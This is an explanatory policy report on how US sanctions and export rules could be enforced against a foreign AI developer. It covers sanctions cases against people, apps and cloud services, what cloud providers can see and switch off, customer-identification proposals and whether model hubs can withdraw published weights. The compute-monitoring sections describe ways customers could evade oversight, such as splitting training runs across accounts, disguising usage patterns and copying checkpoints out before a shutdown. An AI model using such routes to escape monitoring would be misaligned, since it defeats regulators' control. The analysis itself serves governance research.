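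The security firm Silent Push had found the accounts by following Liu's usernames across sites. Its *Numerous Western Companies May Still Need to Ban FUNNULL Admin Accounts* identifies accounts on 15 services, including WordPress, Vercel and the model hub Hugging Face, where his username was xxl4. Liu had renamed a Facebook group on 22 June, more than three weeks after the listing. YouTube had already taken down his channel, so at least one platform seems to have found his account without help.

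The companies gave Krebs quite different answers:

- LinkedIn deleted the account within hours of his inquiry. It said it does not provide paid services to sanctioned people, but would not say whether Liu's account was a paid one.
- Meta, which owns Facebook, said sanctions do not always forbid someone from having a presence on its platform. It removed Liu's account, pages and groups the same day for violating its policies.
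- GitHub said it locks sanctioned users' accounts instead of deleting them, and keeps their public code available.
- PayPal replied four days later with a general statement about its work against financial crime.

Meta and GitHub's legal argument has some merit. IEEPA does not let the president regulate personal communications that transfer nothing of value, or trade in publications and similar materials, so a free social media page or a public code archive may be lawful in some cases. PayPal's position is harder to assess because a payment account can hold and move money, and PayPal did not explain in its statement whether it had frozen Liu's account.

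Mark Rasch, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told Krebs that banks have well-established ways to find sanctioned customers, while technology companies are often worse at it, especially with services that anyone can sign up for in a few clicks. He thought the technology companies' legal risk depended on whether OFAC was willing to enforce the rules. In January 2024, Senator Mark Warner had already accused Google's and Facebook's parent companies of ignoring sanctions in their advertising businesses, according to Rappler's *US Senate panel urges Treasury Dept make tech firms comply sanctions*.

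Searching by username can also lead to the wrong person. Liu's name is common, so Silent Push could not confirm that every account it examined was his, and it rejected some leads as obvious false matches. A platform that closed every account in the name of Liu Lizhi would have cut off people unconnected to Funnull.

### The International Criminal Court

Officials of the International Criminal Court (ICC) lost their accounts much faster. In February 2025 President Trump declared an emergency under IEEPA over the court's investigations of Americans and Israelis, and sanctioned its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. The administration later sanctioned several of the court's judges. One of them, Nicolas Guillou of France, told Le Monde that Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts immediately, according to heise online's *How a French judge was digitally cut off by the USA*. Companies such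 as Expedia also cancelled his online bookings at once.

Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge listed in August 2025, lost her credit cards and her Amazon and Google accounts, The Guardian reported in *Credit cards cancelled, Google accounts closed* (2026). In an Associated Press interview carried by the Guyana Inquirer, she said that e-books she had bought vanished from her device and that Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, stopped responding to her.

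The judges are on the SDN List, and American companies generally may not serve them, so cutting off most of their services was not over-blocking in the strict sense. Cutting off Prost's e-books is more doubtful, because IEEPA's exemption for publications (the informational-materials exemption, or Berman Amendment) arguably allowed Amazon to leave her access to them. But closing a whole account is simpler than working out which parts of it are exempt.

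Cutting off the court's other staff would clearly have been over-blocking, because the court itself was not under sanctions until October 2026. Whether Microsoft came close to doing this is disputed. *Life under sanctions* cites a May 2025 Associated Press report that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had ended or suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* adds that Microsoft said it had stayed in contact with the court while Khan's account was being disconnected.

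Microsoft later apologised to a committee of the British Parliament for an inaccuracy in its evidence and asked for a correction. It maintains that the ICC decided which users had access, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. Both sides agree that Khan lost the account but disagree about who was responsible. If Microsoft is right, the court cut off its own prosecutor, perhaps to protect everyone else's email. A company or university that rents AI services for thousands of employees could face the same choice if the government sanctioned one of them.

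The Trump administration continued to sanction officials of the International Criminal Court in August 2026, adding its president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior trial lawyer, Abdoulaye Seye (Lee, 2026, *US hits ICC president and senior prosecutor with sanctions*). On 9 October it sanctioned the court itself. Quell (2026), in *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court*, described the effect as cutting the court off from dollars, financial services and technology companies.

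This time, American businesses have six months, running into April 2027, to end their dealings with the court, according to Lee (2026), in *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions*. OFAC also issued four general licences the same day, one of which covers certain transactions related to telecommunications and enterprise software, according to Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026). A technology company therefore has time to plan the end of its service to the court, which it did not have when it had to close a judge's account at once. The legal position may still change, because three of the judges are suing to overturn both their own sanctions and the underlying executive order, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

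### TikTok and WeChat in 2020

The orders against TikTok and WeChat targeted products rather than people. On 6 August 2020, President Trump signed two orders under IEEPA, one against TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, and the other against WeChat, a messaging and payment app owned by the Chinese company Tencent. He argued that the apps could give the Chinese government access to Americans' data. The orders prohibited transactions that the Secretary of Commerce would identify 45 days later.

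The Commerce Department published its lists on Friday 18 September. From that Sunday, American app stores would have to stop offering both apps and their updates. Companies would also have to stop processing WeChat payments in the United States and stop providing WeChat with hosting and with content delivery through the local servers that make an app load quickly. The same hosting and delivery bans would apply to TikTok from 12 November. People who already had the apps could keep them, but without updates or nearby servers the apps would gradually have stopped working properly.

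App stores therefore knew for six weeks that restrictions were coming, but had only two days' notice of exactly what they would have to remove. In the end, they did not have to remove anything. Laurel Beeler, a federal magistrate judge in San Francisco, blocked the WeChat restrictions that weekend, before they took effect. She found that WeChat's users had raised serious questions under the First Amendment, partly because many Chinese speakers in the United States had no real substitute for the app.

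The Commerce Department had meanwhile postponed TikTok's removal by a week to allow for a possible sale. On 27 September, hours before the new deadline, Judge Carl Nichols in Washington blocked that ban too. He thought it probably exceeded the president's powers under IEEPA, because people used TikTok to exchange informational materials and personal communications. On 30 October, a judge in Philadelphia blocked the hosting restrictions in a case brought by three TikTok creators. President Biden revoked both orders in June 2021.

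An AI order under IEEPA could also be blocked in court. Chatbots produce text and pictures for their users too, so a developer or its customers could make arguments similar to those that judges accepted in 2020, quickly enough to stop the bans from starting.

### TikTok in January 2025

Congress avoided the limits in IEEPA by passing a separate statute, the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, in April 2024. The act named ByteDance and TikTok, and gave ByteDance 270 days to sell the app. From 19 January 2025, when that period ended, the act barred app stores from distributing, maintaining or updating TikTok in the United States, and barred hosting companies from helping anyone else do so.

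The potential penalties under the TikTok law were far larger than any OFAC has imposed on a technology company. An app store or hosting company that broke the law could owe $5,000 for every American who accessed, maintained or updated the app as a result. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so if all of them had done so, one company could have owed $850 billion.

The Supreme Court upheld the law on Friday 17 January. The outgoing Biden administration said it would leave enforcement to President Trump, who was due to take office on Monday, but TikTok said this did not give its service providers enough assurance. TikTok stopped working for American users at about 10:30 p.m. Eastern time on Saturday. By about 11 p.m., an hour before the ban began, Apple and Google had removed it from their app stores. Apple also removed ten other ByteDance apps, including the video editor CapCut, the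 game Marvel Snap and the AI homework helper Gauth.

TikTok was back about 14 hours later. On Sunday Trump announced on social media that he would delay the ban, and that companies which had kept TikTok running before his order would not be liable. TikTok's hosting companies accepted this, although he was not yet president. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their app stores even after he signed an order on Monday telling the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. They restored it on 13 February, after the attorney general assured them in writing that they would not face penalties. Trump extended the delay several times, until a new joint venture took over TikTok's American operations in January 2026.

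Apple and Google had good reason to be careful. A president can decline to enforce a statute but cannot repeal it, and a later administration might have sued over downloads during the delay. A social media post offered little protection to a company that could owe $5,000 per user. The hosting companies faced the same penalty but made the opposite choice, so the size of the penalty does not fully explain the companies' decisions.

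Several other things made the removal easy. Two companies controlled nearly all American app downloads, and each only had to withdraw a listing it could find by name. Their lawyers had almost nine months to prepare, and the Supreme Court had just upheld the law. TikTok also shut down its own service, so nobody had to force it offline. These conditions all applied at once, so it is hard to know how much each contributed.

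### Finding the target takes longer than removing it

Technology companies can usually remove something within hours once they know where it is. LinkedIn and Meta did this as soon as a journalist asked about Liu's accounts. It took five weeks for somebody to connect those accounts to the name on the sanctions list, and a similar connection took two years in Apple's case. TikTok required no such search because each app store had one listing for it.

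The judges' accounts were probably easier to find than Liu's. Online shoppers generally use their legal names and provide a payment card and a delivery address. Liu had old accounts, many of them free, under several nicknames at companies with little reason to check his identity. OFAC published two of the nicknames, but a screening system that compares only legal names would ignore them.

The government could shorten companies' searches by sending them more than a name. If an emergency order covered a foreign AI laboratory, officials could give each cloud provider and model hub the usernames, payment details and internet addresses they had already linked to the laboratory. Silent Push did much the same for Liu using public information, and its list was specific enough for several companies to act on. Officials would have to be reasonably sure of the links, since a company would be unlikely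 to question such a list from the government.

An order that named a product would be faster still to carry out, but easier to evade. SIS's apps stayed on sale under new owners, and an AI developer could release the same model under another name. The order could also cover successors and modified versions, but then app stores and hubs would again have to search for matches and judge whether two products were really the same.

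An AI emergency might also leave no time to prepare. Apple and Google had 270 days before they removed TikTok. The 2020 bans allowed only two days, but the courts stopped them, so no one knows whether that would have been enough. A store could probably take down one named app within a few hours of an order, but its lawyers would first have to decide whether the order was valid and exactly which products it covered. In January 2025, Congress and the Supreme Court had already settled most of those questions.

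## What can a cloud provider see, and what can it switch off?

A cloud provider can see how many machines a customer rents, how heavily they are used and who pays for them, but usually not what they are computing. It can switch off any of the machines within minutes. A training run for a leading AI model is far too big to hide from the company that hosts it. But an existing model may run on a single server, which the provider would struggle to tell apart from thousands of ordinary ones.

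### What the provider's records show

Small customers often give a cloud provider very little information. In 2021, the Commerce Department asked what providers collected before opening an account. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, respondents described no standard set of information, but providers normally asked for an email address and a payment method. Providers also log the IP addresses customers connect from, which give a rough location unless the customer uses a VPN.

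Large customers find it harder to stay anonymous. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that AI chips are so scarce that anyone who wants thousands of them has to ask in advance. An order worth tens of millions of dollars usually goes through a sales team, which may already check who the buyer is, if only to make sure it can pay.

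Providers charge for AI chips by the hour, so their billing records show how many chips of each type a customer used and for how long. Providers also know how the machines are connected, because customers have to specify this when ordering. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) suggests that providers could use such records to estimate how much computation a job has used and to tell training from inference (running a finished model to answer requests).

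Training and inference tend to look different from outside. Training keeps thousands of closely connected chips near full power for weeks, with heavy traffic between them. The load from inference usually rises and falls with the number of users. A provider that runs its own data centre can measure both power and traffic, but a customer who expects to be checked might be able to disguise the pattern. Heim and colleagues list such evasion among the problems researchers still have to solve.

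### What stays hidden

The provider generally can't find out what data a customer is training on, or whether the customer has tested the model for dangerous abilities, without looking at the customer's code and files. Its contracts normally forbid it from looking at these. Some providers also sell "confidential computing", in which the hardware keeps data encrypted even while working on it, so that the provider's staff can't read it. The provider can still see how many chips the job uses and how much the customer is billed.

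A reseller hides its customers from the American cloud provider, which sees one large account in the reseller's name. Microsoft similarly saw the reseller rather than the customer in some of its software sales in Russia. If the reseller is abroad and keeps no record of its customers' identities, a subpoena to the provider will not reveal them either.

Shell companies cause a similar problem, because the name on the account is real but doesn't reveal who controls the company. Egan and Heim hoped for help from a federal rule that, starting in January 2024, required companies to report their ultimate owners to the Treasury. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so someone renting servers through a Delaware shell company no longer has to file that report.

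Sometimes there is no separate provider. Several of the largest AI developers own their data centres or have close partnerships with the companies that do. A developer that runs its own machines knows exactly what they are being used for, but the government then has to rely on that developer to carry out an order against itself.

### How much computing gives a customer away

The 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of the advertised maximum for the H100, an AI chip that Nvidia released in 2022.

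- Total chip time: 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds
- In days: 2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 86,400 = about 2.9 million chip-days
- With 30,000 chips: 2.9 million ÷ 30,000 = about 96 days

If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, the cluster draws 42 megawatts, roughly as much as 35,000 American homes, which no provider could overlook. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that only 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide had more than 10 megawatts of capacity in 2023, and most of those did not hold AI chips. There are more now, but officials looking for a run of this size would still have fairly few companies to contact.

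Smaller jobs are much harder to notice. The table compares four, at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour.

| Job | Chips | Duration | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Training with 10^26 operations | 30,000 | 96 days | $139 million |
| One of 20 accounts sharing that training run | 1,500 | 96 days | $6.9 million |
| Adapting an existing model with 10^22 operations | 64 | 4.5 days | $14,000 |
| Running an existing model on one server | 8 | 96 days | $37,000 |

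Splitting a training run across 20 accounts would make each account look like a mid-sized customer. It would also make training harder, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and work best in a single connected cluster. Better training methods may be a bigger problem for detection. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halved every year, after three years the first job in the table would need 3,750 chips instead of 30,000.

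The last two jobs cost about as much as an ordinary company might spend on its website or data analysis. But a single server could produce 1,600 tokens (pieces of text about three-quarters of a word long) per second, or about 100 million words a day, if the model needed 2 × 10^11 operations per token and the server's eight chips ran at a tenth of the speed assumed for training. If an emergency order banned the use of a dangerous model already in circulation, the provider would need a name, an account number or a tip to find customers running it.

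### Four ways to cut a customer off

The mildest step is to revoke the customer's keys, the secret codes that its software uses to request actions from the provider, such as starting a server. This blocks new requests, although temporary passes issued before the keys were revoked may keep working for some hours. Machines that are already running usually keep running. Revoking keys is most useful when someone has stolen them from a lawful customer, who can get new ones and continue working.

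Suspending the account is more drastic because it stops the customer from logging in or renting anything else. Machines already running may also stop, depending on the provider and the reason for the suspension. If the customer's email, website and payroll system run from the same account as its AI work, it may lose them all.

The provider can also stop the machines themselves, which ends the computation at once but may not set a training run back much. Developers regularly save copies of the partly trained weights, called checkpoints, so that they can recover from hardware failures. If the provider stops the run on day 60, the developer might lose only an hour's work, as long as it can still access the last checkpoint and rent chips elsewhere.

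Copying a 2-terabyte checkpoint over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 27 minutes. If a provider spends the morning getting legal advice before it stops the machines, the model could already have been copied elsewhere. The provider would do better to block outgoing traffic first, which is also easier to reverse than shutting down the machines if the lawyers decide that the order does not apply.

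A provider would probably hurt an AI developer most by keeping its data and refusing to hand it over. The developer can rent other machines, but replacing a checkpoint might cost it $100 million. If the developer is on the SDN List, the provider may have to withhold the weights, since they are arguably property in which a blocked person has an interest. The provider could then neither return nor delete them. Under a service ban, the provider would instead have to determine whether letting the developer download its files was itself a forbidden service.

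Preserving data also protects evidence. Many cloud systems delete data automatically after a set period or when a customer stops paying, so the provider has to turn off deletion before it closes the account.

Egan and Heim see the ability to cut off access as the main advantage of controlling cloud services instead of chip sales. A provider can limit how much computing power a customer gets and withdraw it at any time, whereas a government cannot recall a chip once it has reached another country, or control what the buyer does with it.

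### Rules that would make providers identify their customers

American cloud providers must obey sanctions, but no general rule requires them to verify who their customers are. President Trump tried to change this on 19 January 2021, when he used IEEPA to order the Commerce Department to propose rules for identifying foreign customers (Executive Order 13984).

The department took three years to do so. It asked for comments in September 2021, received 21, and published its proposal in January 2024. By then, President Biden's 2023 AI order had also told it to make providers report large training runs by foreign customers.

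Under the proposal, a provider would have to verify the identities of its foreign customers and make its foreign resellers verify those of theirs. When a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, the provider would have to report the customer's identity and the training run to Commerce. A foreign reseller would have to report such runs to its American provider or lose the right to resell the service. A provider could get an exemption from the identification rules by showing that it already followed good practices against abuse.

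Commerce would have to investigate and consult other departments before using the proposed power to bar foreign customers, so the power would work better against a provider's long-standing problem customers than in a sudden emergency.

Trump revoked the 2023 order, which had called for the training reports. He left his own 2021 order in place, but Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule under it. Nearly six years after that order, American providers can still decide how much information to request from most of their customers.

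### The ban on cloud services to Russia

OFAC has already used IEEPA to stop some cloud services. Its 2024 ban on certain services to Russia covered two types of business software delivered over the internet. The first is enterprise management software, which includes programs for accounting, customer records and supply chains. The second is design and manufacturing software, which includes programs engineers use to draw parts and control machine tools.

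During the three months' notice, Notion, an American maker of note-taking and project management software, told users in Russia that it would close their accounts on 9 September, three days before the ban began. Because of OFAC's exclusions, a provider that cut off everyone with a Russian address would lose some lawful customers.

The ban is an imperfect precedent for AI, because it was easier for providers to comply with than most AI orders would be. A company that sells accounting software knows what its product does, so it only had to work out which customers were in Russia. The ban did not single out rented servers in general, which customers can use for anything. If an order forbade renting servers for AI training, the provider would have to work out both where the customer was and what the servers were being used for.

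### Renting American chips in other countries

In 2009 BIS advised that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). This left a gap in export controls, because a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced American chip could rent one in Malaysia.

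In January 2026 the House of Representatives tried to close this gap by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, sees the vote as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover such use. The bill had not become law when he wrote in June.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted in November without waiting for it. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect on 19 November, before the public could comment. BIS will take comments until 19 January 2027. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce relied on ECRA to skip the usual procedure.

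The rule deals with the old advice by regulating the chips instead of the rental. Anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or transfers them abroad, needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China. The rule also covers later changes of use, so a data centre in Thailand that bought its chips for local customers needs a licence to rent them to a Chinese laboratory.

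BIS measures computing power as "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. The threshold is 12 million units, or roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 units each. At the speed assumed earlier, a cluster of that size would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the rule covers customers far smaller than those the 2023 order was concerned with. However, a data centre could still rent 94 eight-chip servers to Chinese companies without reaching the threshold.

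The rule counts together data centres that share their work over a network, so operators cannot avoid it by spreading a customer's work across several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises companies with several sites to check whether BIS would count the sites as one, and to consider keeping the machines for affected customers separate.

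Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will consider applications case by case, and it exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. Separately, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the suppliers file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

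In practice, this is a customer identification rule for data centres abroad. Operators must investigate who their customers are and who directly or indirectly owns them, or risk losing their supply of American chips. Nvidia had pressured operators before the rule came out. Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that the company's overseas cloud partners faced a 51% non-Chinese quota.

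However, the new rule does not seem to cover chips that have never left the United States, because its licence requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. A Chinese company may need to find a licensed data centre to rent a thousand chips in Singapore, but not in Virginia. The Remote Access Security Act or an order under IEEPA could close that gap.

### Should providers have to know their customers?

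Egan and Heim want providers to carry out KYC checks on any customer, foreign or American, whose computing use passes a high threshold. In 2023 they suggested initially setting the threshold at the level of the largest models of the time, such as GPT-4. A provider would collect a company's registration papers and the names of its directors and owners, and check them against government records. It would also ask what the computing power was for and whether the customer was renting it out to others. It would tell the government about "high-risk" customers, such as those with unexplained funding or ties to a sanctioned organisation.

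The scheme would also require providers to track each customer's total use. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cutting off access at 100% if the customer has not passed the checks. In the 96-day training run above, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, the warnings would come on days 48 and 77. That is rather late, so the scheme depends mostly on providers doing the checks when a customer places its order.

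The argument for recording customers' owners in advance is strong where an emergency order names a laboratory. A provider with those records can search them on the first day, instead of writing to thousands of companies to ask who they are. Better records could also reduce over-blocking. In June 2026, Anthropic took two models offline for everyone after an order under export control law, because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality.

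Even so, the proposed checks would not fully match OFAC's rules. Egan and Heim define an owner as someone who holds at least 25% of a company or has substantial control over it. If three people on the SDN List each hold 20% and none of them controls the company, the provider would not have to record any of them. But together they own 60%, so the company is blocked under the 50 Percent Rule. A government that wanted KYC to support sanctions would also have to make providers record smaller shareholdings.

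Many of the companies and groups that commented on the 2021 plans expected substantial costs. Their concern is reasonable given what banks spend on similar work. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022. But they argue that only a handful of customers would exceed the threshold, and that those customers buy from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which can afford the checks. Microsoft had itself proposed KYC for AI.

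This argument is convincing for Egan and Heim's own scheme but not for Commerce's 2024 proposal, which covers foreign customers of every size. They suggest combining the two, with light checks for everyone and detailed ones for the largest users. Even light checks would add costs for accounts that bring in very little money, and some providers might drop customers from countries where documents are hard to verify.

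Privacy is a harder objection. Customers trust cloud providers with trade secrets and personal data, and may leave if they think the government is watching. Egan and Heim answer that providers already hold the billing data they need and would not have to read any code or files. Heim and colleagues add that privacy laws such as the European Union's protect people much more than companies, and that the scheme would mostly affect a few large companies. They also hope confidential computing could one day let a customer prove facts about its training run without revealing anything else.

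These replies work as long as the government only wants to know who is using a lot of computing power. An order against a particular use, or a blocked laboratory hiding behind small accounts, would create pressure to look inside the machines. Confidential computing might then prevent the provider from complying.

If only American providers check their customers, customers who want privacy can go elsewhere, and some commenters on the 2021 plans doubted that the checks would stop anyone determined. Egan and Heim accept that acting alone could weaken the American industry over time. They recommend agreeing common standards with allies, backed if necessary by the threat of withholding chips. The November rule uses that threat without first agreeing standards. It gives data centre operators abroad a reason to check their customers whether or not their governments agree, but only while they need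 American chips, so an operator using only Chinese chips would have no such reason.

In an AI emergency, the main objection to KYC above a threshold is that it misses small workloads. Egan and Heim acknowledge that their scheme leaves out inference, and that some smaller models already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons. They would leave these risks to other safeguards, because a lower threshold would cover so many customers that the reports would be of little use.

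One proposal is for providers to share information so they can detect customers who split a large job into small ones. One provider might see nothing unusual about a customer with 1,500 chips, but 20 providers comparing their records could find the same owner behind all 20 accounts. Competition law may restrict such sharing, so the proposal includes official guidance or new legislation. Another option is private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

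None of this would find a single server running a copied model. Its operator might have passed every identity check, or might be using an account stolen from a company that had. If the account was stolen, checks on the customer would lead investigators to that company, and the provider would have to notice unusual activity on the account.

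## Can a model hub withdraw a model that people have already downloaded?

A model hub can take down a model's page within minutes and close the publisher's account, but it cannot delete copies that people have already downloaded. Removing the page mainly affects people who haven't downloaded the model yet and those who rely on its publisher for new versions. It is also unclear whether an order under IEEPA could force a hub to remove a model, because the statute protects trade in publications and no court has decided whether model weights count as publications.

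### How a model spreads

A developer publishes a model by uploading its weights to a repository, a folder on the hub that holds the files and their earlier versions. Other people download the files, usually for free. Some upload altered versions to their own repositories. They may have fine-tuned the model (trained it further for a particular task) or quantized it (stored its numbers less precisely so that it fits on cheaper hardware). The original developer has no control over the accounts that hold these altered versions.

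All this can start within minutes of a release. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026 (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*). Half an hour before the release, nearly 3,700 developers were waiting to download the model. Half an hour after it, the model had more than 4,000 likes on Hugging Face, a record for the site. 李 (2026), in *月之暗面全栈开源Kimi K3，引爆全球开发者社区，登顶“抱抱脸”平台趋势榜榜首*, also reported that the cloud companies Nebius, Baseten and Fireworks had adapted their systems to run it by the end of the first day.

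Alibaba's Qwen is the most widely used family of open-weight models. Fortune (2026) reported more than 3 billion downloads of Alibaba's open models in six months, or about 16 million a day. Automated systems often download the same files again each time they start, so this figure doesn't measure the number of users. The number of modified versions is probably a better guide to how hard a model would be to remove. Alibaba claims more than 300,000. Hugging Face counted 151,448 on its own site, with another 180 to 210 appearing every day, according to an August report quoted by Constellation Research.

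Running a model can be much harder than copying it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers in its weights). At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, so running the model requires at least 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Five eight-chip servers would be enough and would cost about $1,900 a day at $2 per chip per hour. Most people who want to use K3 therefore have to go through a cloud provider, which can be ordered to restrict access. A model with 30 billion parameters, quantized to half a byte each, takes up only 15 gigabytes and runs on a good gaming computer.

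### What a hub can take back

Hugging Face has the contractual power to act quickly. Its *Terms of Service* (2022) allow it to remove any content it has concerns about, and to suspend or close an account without notice or a reason. It still reserved these rights in 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. Users must also comply with US sanctions and export controls, but opening a free account takes little more than a name and an email address. Funnull's administrator apparently had a free account.

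Under the same terms, anyone who makes a repository public gives every other user a permanent, irrevocable licence to copy and modify its contents. When a user closes an account, Hugging Face tries to delete that user's own repositories within 90 days, but not the copies other people have made. Sanctions law could override the licence, but it would not retrieve those copies.

A hub can also try to block access from a particular country, usually by refusing connections from internet addresses there, but users can get around this with a VPN. GitHub, the main site for sharing code, restricts users in some sanctioned places but has no way to limit access to a single repository by country.

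If an order covered modified versions as well, the hub would first have to find them. Checking 151,448 Qwen versions at five minutes each would take a hundred employees more than three weeks, and two more employees would have to work full time checking new versions. Many uploaders label their model with the one it came from, so software could do most of the checking, but someone trying to evade the order would leave the label off.

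Removed models also turn up on other sites. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week somebody had posted them as a torrent, a way of sharing files directly between users' computers with no central host. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but the model stayed in circulation and people soon built other models on it.

Chinese developers don't need a leak, because China has its own model hubs. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* notes that Alibaba updates Qwen both on Hugging Face and on its own platform, ModelScope, which an American order could not easily shut down. Developers in China have used ModelScope and unofficial mirrors since 2023, when the Chinese government cut off access to Hugging Face.

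### GitHub, Iran and Crimea

A hub that is unsure what sanctions allow may restrict lawful users. In July 2019, GitHub restricted accounts in Iran, Syria, Crimea and other sanctioned places. Users there kept their public repositories but lost access to their private ones and any paid services, often without a chance to save their work. Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, said the company did not believe the law let it warn them. Some Iranians living elsewhere said GitHub had restricted their accounts too.

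In January 2021, after about two years of talks with OFAC, GitHub announced that it had a licence to serve developers in Iran. The licence covers free and paid accounts, for individuals and organisations. It does not oblige GitHub's payment processors to take part, and GitHub warns that they may still refuse payments from Iran.

GitHub still offers developers in Crimea and the separatist areas of Donetsk and Luhansk only limited free services, for personal communications, and it bars developers in North Korea altogether. It determines users' locations from sources such as internet addresses and payment history, not from their nationality, and lets them appeal mistakes. But it believes the law does not let restricted users download or delete their own private repositories. They can make a private repository public, but they can't reverse the change. A restricted AI researcher could therefore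 recover an unpublished model from a private repository only by making the repository public.

### How the Tornado Cash code came back

OFAC went further on 8 August 2022, when it added the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash to the SDN List. The listing named a service and its blockchain addresses rather than a person or an ordinary company. GitHub removed the project's code the same day and suspended its developers' accounts. The code was public and much of it was of academic interest, so later that month Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, posted a copy on GitHub for teaching and research, which GitHub left up.

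On 13 September OFAC clarified that Americans could copy the code, put it online, teach it and print it in textbooks, as long as they did not carry out a forbidden transaction with Tornado Cash. GitHub restored the original repositories about nine days later, at first as read-only copies. The removal had lasted more than six weeks, mostly because OFAC had not explained at the start how its listing applied to code.

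Meanwhile, six users of Tornado Cash had sued the Treasury with funding from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. They lost in the trial court but won on appeal in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024). The outcome depended on Tornado Cash's smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain that run automatically when someone sends them instructions. The developers had given up the power to change or delete the main contracts, so nobody could stop others, including the North Korean hackers OFAC was worried about, from using them.

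IEEPA lets the government block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that ownership includes the power to keep others out. Nobody had that power over the unchangeable smart contracts. The Treasury argued that they were at least contracts or services, which its regulations also treat as property. The court replied that a contract needs two parties and a service needs someone to perform it, while these programs ran without anyone's help. It accepted that this left a gap in the 1977 statute but thought Congress should fill it.

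The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the SDN List in March 2025 and then argued that the lawsuit over the listing was over, but the trial judge formally set the listing aside in April. The criminal case against Roman Storm continued because it concerned his conduct, not whether the code was property.

### Why weights are a harder case

*Van Loon* would not help a hub much, because Kimi K3's page on Hugging Face can be changed. Moonshot and Hugging Face can each replace or delete the files. Under Hugging Face's terms, people who upload content still own it. The Tornado Cash contracts ran on a public network with no single host that could switch them off, while K3 needs a room full of servers that someone owns.

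A copy on an American company's own disk is closer to the contracts in *Van Loon*, because Moonshot cannot change it or take it away. But unlike those contracts, the disk has an owner, so the company would need to argue instead that Moonshot no longer has an interest in the copy. That would depend partly on the licence. If anyone can use the model for free, Moonshot's remaining interest is slight. If large users have to pay Moonshot, OFAC could easily find an interest.

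The ruling also binds only the federal courts in three states, and another appeals court might define property more broadly. OFAC's answer about the Tornado Cash code is probably more useful to a hub, since it applied nationwide and dealt directly with posting copies online. But it was about source code that people could read and study, and OFAC has not said whether it would treat weights the same way.

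### Is a model a publication or a tool?

A hub's other defence is IEEPA's informational-materials exemption. The president may not use the act to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials in any format. Congress added the exemption in 1988, after officials had used sanctions to stop books and magazines at the border, and broadened it in 1994. The statute's non-exhaustive list of examples includes publications, films, photographs, compact disks and news feeds.

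The argument that the exemption for informational materials covers weights rests partly on how people use them. Developers publish weights, usually with a paper explaining how they made the model, and researchers download them to study, criticise and adapt. People need a machine to read weights, but they also need one to read a compact disk, which the exemption covers. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The exemption also helped defeat the 2020 ban on TikTok, because the app carries its users' videos. A hub carries papers, data and discussion as well as models, so banning it from carrying a laboratory's work might indirectly restrict informational materials.

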